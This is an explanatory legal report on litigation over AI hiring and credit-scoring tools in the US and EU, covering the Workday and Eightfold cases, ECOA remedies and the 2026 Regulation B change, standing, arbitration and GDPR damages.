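Three years after suing, the applicants still had trouble getting the figures. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused two of their main requests, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

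The applicants had asked for data from Workday's own bias tests. The magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected these data, because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants had also asked for records that Workday's customers held on job applicants. The magistrate judge held that Workday didn't control these records because it had no right to obtain them on demand, even though its contracts let it hand them over under a court order. Some third parties that the applicants had subpoenaed said the applicants should ask Workday.

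The applicants did win access to workforce reports that Workday had prepared for the government, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. These reports are a poor substitute for applicant records because the standard federal form counts employees by race and sex but not by age, and it doesn't cover rejected applicants.

The privilege ruling gives companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, as Maatman and colleagues recommend. A company can then announce that it tests its software while withholding the results from the people suing it.

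### The 2026 rulings and Workday's defence

On 6 March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees can, HR Dive notes. Their rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin, Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so older applicants can't bring these claims there. Workday argued that Congress had tried and failed to extend the ADEA to applicants. Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments, and she found the EEOC's longstanding view that the law covers applicants persuasive.

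The collective depends on this point, and Workday wanted an appeals court to decide it immediately. Lin refused in July because an early appeal would not bring the case materially closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday can raise the point again after a final judgment, so the thousands of people who joined could win at trial and then lose on appeal if the court reads the statute differently.

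California law may give the applicants another basis for their claims. Maatman and colleagues explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under the state's anti-discrimination law. The applicants allege that Workday designs and controls its tools at its California headquarters and that the screening and rejections originate there. Workday objected that California was regulating hiring in other states. Lin answered that a state can regulate conduct within its own borders no matter where the affected applicant lives.

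Workday also argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that a company can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. If other courts follow her, an applicant in Ohio could sue a California vendor under California law without proving that the Ohio employer was also liable.

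In the same ruling, Lin let a disability claim proceed from a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that the software can treat medical leave and gaps in employment as signs of illness. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the applicants had not asked permission to add it.

Workday denies discriminating. It told HR Dive that its products focus on human decision-making and that it doesn't train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. It has also told the court that customers can switch off or ignore its AI features. After the June ruling, Workday said that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

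The point about customers could defeat many claims if employers rarely relied on the scores. The point about training is weaker against a disparate-impact claim, because software that never sees an applicant's age can still favour recent graduates.

All of Lin's rulings concern which claims can proceed and who can join them. As of July 2026, no judge or jury had found that Workday's software disadvantages any group or that it caused any of Mobley's rejections. The collective covers only age claims. Mobley's request to represent a class was still pending in February, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin had questioned in January whether the applicants' lawyers could handle a class action, saying evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel".

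### Applicant scores as consumer reports

On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in a California state court. Eightfold's software scores applicants for large employers. The case has since moved to federal court. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its scores are consumer reports, so the FCRA applies. By making this argument instead of alleging discrimination, they are trying to avoid the need for statistics.

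The job seekers suing Eightfold allege that it scraped personal data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*. They also allege that its software labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before anyone reads their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) reports that Kistler told the New York Times that applicants get no feedback and so can't address the problem.

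If the score that Owen's employer used were a consumer report, he would have the same rights as with a background check, including an advance copy, a notice naming the supplier, and the right to see his file and dispute errors. Before getting the score, the employer would have to tell him in a separate document that it might obtain one, and get his written permission. The vendor would also have to get the employer to certify that it follows these rules. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* lists the lack of such certifications among the plaintiffs' complaints. The advance copy would help Owen most, because it might show him that his forklift licence was missing while the employer had yet to decide. A request for his file might reveal less, since the FCRA lets an agency withhold risk scores and similar predictors.

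Eightfold answers that it is a software company. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that the FCRA doesn't apply to software that analyses information people provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also denies compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

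The dispute therefore depends partly on where Eightfold gets its data. The FCRA exempts reports that contain only a company's first-hand information about its own dealings with a person, and Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* suggests that the court may consider whether this exemption covers hiring tools. If Eightfold did add information from other sources, it would have difficulty using the exemption.

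Owen has a weaker case than Kistler and Bhaumik because the software ranked him using only the CV he submitted. He could point out that the FCRA's definition of a reporting agency covers companies that evaluate information as well as those that assemble it. The vendor would reply that it supplied a tool for the employer's own use and never reported on him to anyone. A victory based on scraped data would not settle whether the FCRA covers a vendor whose software evaluates only what applicants submit.

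The CFPB's withdrawn 2024 circular supports the applicants' view. Eightfold filed its last brief on the motion to dismiss in July 2026, and the court had not yet ruled. Even if the applicants win on the law, they may not get much money, because the FCRA's fixed damages require a willful violation. Under *Safeco v. Burr*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a company that followed a reasonable but mistaken reading of the law did not act willfully.

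### Arbitration, deadlines and the question of who decided

Some applicants can't bring a case like Mobley's because they accepted an arbitration clause in the employer's terms when they created an account to apply for a job. They have to take any dispute to a private arbitrator, and courts generally enforce clauses that also rule out group claims. An applicant with an individual claim would need a statistician and the employer's data to argue about one lost job. The clause doesn't bind the EEOC, but that is little help now that the agency has closed its disparate-impact investigations. It also doesn't automatically protect the software vendor, though the vendor may try to rely on it.

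Deadlines also exclude many people who learn too late that software ranked them. People who join a collective can usually rely on the first plaintiff's charge to the EEOC, even if they never filed their own. The FCRA's two-year limit runs from when a person discovers the violation, which gives the FCRA theory in the Eightfold case an advantage for people who learn about a score late.

Even an applicant who sues in time has to show which tool rejected him. Suppose Owen is 52 and suspects age bias. A parser processed his CV, a model ranked it, and a recruiter read only the top 40 applications. The vendor can say that the employer chose the cutoff, and the employer can say that it didn't design the ranking.

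An applicant rejected in the middle of the night can guess that software sent the rejection, but can't tell whose rule it applied. If the employer had set the rule itself, for example by requiring a licence, Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet would protect the vendor. Workday can see which customers have switched on its AI features, but applicants can't. Owen could sue both companies, so neither could blame a company that wasn't being sued, but Mobley would have had to sue more than 100 employers to do the same.

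## Lawsuits over automated credit decisions

Ruth knows whom to sue, because her bank signed the refusal letter, and she has its reasons in writing. It is harder for her to find a law that the bank broke, because a US lender can legally reject someone who would have repaid, as long as it doesn't discriminate and sends a proper notice.

### What a refused borrower can sue for

The ECOA lets borrowers sue a lender that violates any of its requirements. A borrower who is refused credit usually claims either that the lender discriminated or that its notice was defective.

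The simplest discrimination claim is disparate treatment, in which the lender treated an applicant differently because of a legally protected characteristic. A scorecard that took off points for being a woman would be an obvious case. Age is an exception, because a statistically sound scorecard may include it as long as old age doesn't count against the applicant. Few lenders would put race or sex into a model, so disputes over automated lending are mostly about data that looks neutral, such as the college default rate that Earnest used.

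An applicant can sue over a lender's notice even if the lender didn't discriminate. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a lender told a man that his credit references were insufficient. A federal appeals court held that this was not specific enough, since it could mean that he had too few references or that they weren't good enough. Ruth has no such claim because her letter accurately described what the model scored. She would have one if the bank had cited her income when the real reason was her score.

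A lender can defend itself by showing that a clerical or computer error caused the defect despite reasonable precautions. That defence probably wouldn't help a lender that can't tell which factors determined its model's decisions, since choosing a model it can't explain isn't a clerical error.

Borrowers have five years from the violation to sue, and a lender that loses pays their reasonable legal fees. Congress specified that the ECOA doesn't stop borrowers from obtaining a lender's credit standards in discovery. If Ruth sued, she could therefore learn about the 680 cut-off that the bank left out of its letter.

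### What a borrower can win

Actual damages cover financial losses and, in many courts, distress and harm to the borrower's reputation. If the bank had illegally refused Ruth, she could claim the roughly $1,700 in extra interest she paid elsewhere. In a claim over the notice alone, she could recover only the losses the bad notice caused. If an accurate notice would have let her fix an error and refinance six months sooner, she would have lost about $170.

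A court can add punitive damages, which depend partly on how often the lender broke the law and whether it did so intentionally. The ECOA, as published on FindLaw, caps these at $10,000 for an individual and, for a class, at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

The $500,000 figure applies to any lender worth at least $50 million. Dividing it among the class gives:

| Borrowers in the class | Maximum punitive damages each |
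|---|---|
| 50 | $10,000 |
| 500 | $1,000 |
| 50,000 | $10 |

In a class of more than 50, each member can therefore get less in punitive damages than one person suing alone. A lender worth $20 million would pay at most $200,000, which is $4 each for 50,000 borrowers. The Truth in Lending Act, a federal law on loan disclosures, has a similar limit on certain class damages, but with a fixed figure of $1 million, according to the text on GovInfo.

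The ECOA doesn't cap actual damages. If 50,000 borrowers had each lost $1,700, the lender would owe $85 million. The cap on punitive damages matters most when actual losses are small or hard to prove, as they often are with defective notices.

### The change to Regulation B

Federal regulators recognised disparate impact in Regulation B from 1977, calling it the "effects test". It worked much like the four-step test for hiring under Title VII. The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income requirement for overdrafts. This might exclude more women than men, but would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

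The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed this test. Since 21 July the regulation has stated that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" when determining discrimination. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a protected group. For example, a lender could use college default rates even if they penalised Black graduates, unless it chose the measure for that purpose.

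The CFPB also edited a comment on credit scoring. It deleted a warning that borrowers could challenge neutral factors in scoring systems under the effects test, but kept the statement that such systems generally "treat all applicants objectively".

The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. Some opponents argued that disparate impact is especially important for AI models, because intent is so hard to prove. The bureau replied that policy can't override the law, so the dispute turns on how to read the ECOA:

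- **The wording.** The ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The bureau contrasts this with the Fair Housing Act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase the Supreme Court has read as referring to effects. Opponents answer that a neighbouring section of the same act, on home loans, has no such phrase, yet the court applied disparate impact to it too. According to the bureau, the court barely explained that step, and the ECOA has no neighbouring section about effects.
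- **The history.** A Senate report from 1976 told courts that they could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited the Supreme Court's leading case on disparate impact in employment. The bureau considers a committee report too weak to outweigh the text.
- **The damages.** Opponents point out that courts must consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a lender can also miss a notice deadline unintentionally.

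The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ECOA covers disparate impact. Commenters told the bureau that one federal appeals court had held that it does and that two others had assumed so. The bureau's reading of the text is serious, but the bureau has to explain why the Supreme Court's treatment of home loans, which Congress regulated in very similar words, shouldn't apply to the ECOA.

A borrower can still make the argument in court. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. But the ECOA protects lenders that conform in good faith to an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders will probably claim this protection for any model they have used since July. A borrower could reply that the new sentence only interprets the ECOA and gives lenders no instruction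 to conform to.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI filed the first in Washington, DC, in May 2026. Public Citizen, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, describes BLDS and SolasAI as fair lending compliance firms. The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. Both cases appear to be pending.

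Borrowers can't expect much help from other federal agencies in the meantime. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

### What housing and state law still cover

Plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the act allows them. The US housing department has proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but that wouldn't undo the court's ruling. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. It doesn't cover Ruth's car loan or prohibit age discrimination.

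Mortgage applicants also have better evidence than applicants for other consumer loans. Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and sex and report their decisions, and much of this information is public. For other consumer loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex. Someone who suspects a car lender's model has a disparate impact by race therefore has to estimate each applicant's race, usually from surnames and addresses.

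Borrowers seeking car loans, credit cards or personal loans now depend mainly on state law. Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, but not all clearly cover disparate impact. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with stronger laws, and expects the CFPB's reading of federal law to have little influence on how state courts interpret state law. Smith (2026) notes in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that the 14 attorneys general who defended disparate impact in September included lending in their guidance.

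Lenders are challenging state rules too. On 3 September the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's regulation on disparate impact. According to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association says the regulation lets challengers rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require them to show that the gap is large. The association argues that lenders could protect themselves only by considering race, which federal law forbids. It also claims that federal law overrides the regulation. If a court accepted this claim, other states' rules could be at risk as well.

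### Errors that nobody sent to a lender

A borrower who can show that a company broke the law may still be unable to sue in federal court. She needs standing, which means the violation must have caused her a concrete harm.

The leading case began at a car dealership in California in 2011. A credit check on Sergio Ramirez included a TransUnion alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others US companies may not do business with. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

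Ramirez sued under the FCRA on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. An appeals court cut this to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that most of the class had no standing to claim damages for the false alerts. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 members to businesses during the period at issue, and those people had suffered a harm much like defamation. The files of the other 6,332 contained the same alert, but there was no proof that anyone outside TransUnion had seen it, which the majority compared to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a drawer.

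Ruth has standing to sue over her missing card limit because the bureau sent the report to her bank. If the card company left out a million customers' limits, those who hadn't applied for credit since then would probably have to wait to sue until the error harmed them.

The court also rejected every class member's claim that TransUnion had sent badly formatted letters, except Ramirez's, because nobody had shown that the others opened theirs. This is a problem for class actions over adverse action notices. A lender might send 50,000 people the same vague reason, but each of them may have to show that a better notice would have changed what they did. State courts can also hear ECOA claims, and some don't require the same proof of harm.

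### Arbitration clauses

Many lenders use arbitration clauses like those that bind some job applicants. Courts have generally enforced the class-action bans in these clauses since the Supreme Court's decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). An applicant who was refused a loan may have accepted such a clause when she applied online or opened an account with the same bank, even though she never signed a loan agreement.

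In a 2015 study, the CFPB found that card issuers with arbitration clauses held about half of all credit card debt. Fewer than 7% of the customers covered by such clauses knew they couldn't sue in court. The bureau banned clauses that block class actions in 2017, but Congress overturned the ban before companies had to comply.

An individual claim is still possible, since arbitration clauses commonly allow cases in small claims court. Ruth could ask for $1,700 there without a lawyer, but she couldn't realistically prove disparate impact.

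Mortgage applicants are again better off. A federal law of 2010 bans clauses that force borrowers into arbitration over most home loans.

### Two class actions over scores

Mortgage applicants can fail to win class certification even when they have public data and access to a court. In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that Wells Fargo had approved 47% of Black homeowners' completed applications to refinance in 2020, compared with 72% of white homeowners' applications. Borrowers then sued, alleging that the bank's automated underwriting and internal credit score discriminated against Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. They wanted to represent more than 100,000 people. In August 2025 Judge James Donato refused to certify the class because he found that the applicants had not shown a common reason for their results. He did not decide whether the bank had discriminated, and individuals could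 continue with their own claims.

Tenants sued SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants for landlords. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was turned down for a flat even though a public housing voucher would have covered much of her rent. She and other tenants alleged that SafeRent's score relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers, and that this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts had validated the score.

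The SafeRent case concerned housing, not loans, and a settlement doesn't establish that the claim was sound. But the tenants could point to one flaw that affected every voucher holder in the same way. Mortgage applicants have a harder time showing that a single feature of the software explains their refusals, because they apply for different loans and different human underwriters may also review their files.

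### Damages under the GDPR

A borrower in the EU can sue a bank without proving discrimination. Article 79 of the GDPR lets people take a company to court for violating their data protection rights, either where the company is established or where they live. Article 82 entitles them to compensation for financial and non-material harm, such as distress.

In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that anyone seeking compensation under the GDPR must show a breach, actual harm and a causal link between them. The harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies, and a man upset by the party it had linked him with asked for €1,000.

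Later rulings made distress easier to claim. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank accidentally sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone he knew. The CJEU held that fear or annoyance can count as harm if the person proves that they felt it and that the breach caused it. The court has also held that awards under Article 82 may only compensate people, so judges may not increase them to punish a company or deter others. The company has to prove that it was not at fault.

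The hard part for a refused borrower is proving causation. Suppose Ruth's bank illegally let software decide her loan application and never offered a human review. To recover the extra interest she paid another lender, she would have to show that a proper review would probably have got her the loan. The bank could reply that a loan officer would have refused her too. She could more easily claim for the distress of being refused without a human review, but courts award little for that.

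The €1,000 award against SCHUFA in Bamberg suggests that damages in Germany are modest. In January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice upheld an award of €500 to a woman whose phone company had reported a disputed debt to SCHUFA. The loser in a German civil case generally pays both sides' costs, so someone who sues for such a sum risks losing almost as much as they could win.

### Group claims and the EU's liability directives

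Small awards make group claims attractive. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, approved organisations can sue on behalf of consumers to stop illegal conduct and win compensation. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR and of consumer credit law. The privacy group noyb won approval in 2024. Each country decides whether its own residents must opt in, as in Germany, or are included unless they opt out, as in the Netherlands.

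An organisation suing on behalf of a group of applicants still has to prove harm. If a lender ran every application through the same software, it is easy to show that the same breach affected everyone, but a refused applicant who then found a cheaper loan lost no money. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), decided under an older data protection law, the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users on similar grounds, because the claimant sought the same sum for everyone without proving that each person had suffered damage.

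In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made claims over AI systems easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. In certain cases, courts could have presumed that a company's fault caused the software's harmful output unless the company disproved it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so refused borrowers still depend on national rules of evidence.

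The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't fill this gap. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they were not at fault. But it covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. According to its introductory text, purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. A borrower who pays more interest because a scoring model was defective has suffered a purely economic loss, so she can't sue the developer under the directive. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a borrower who became clinically depressed after being refused a loan could try to sue, but she would have to prove that the software was unsafe and that it caused her illness.
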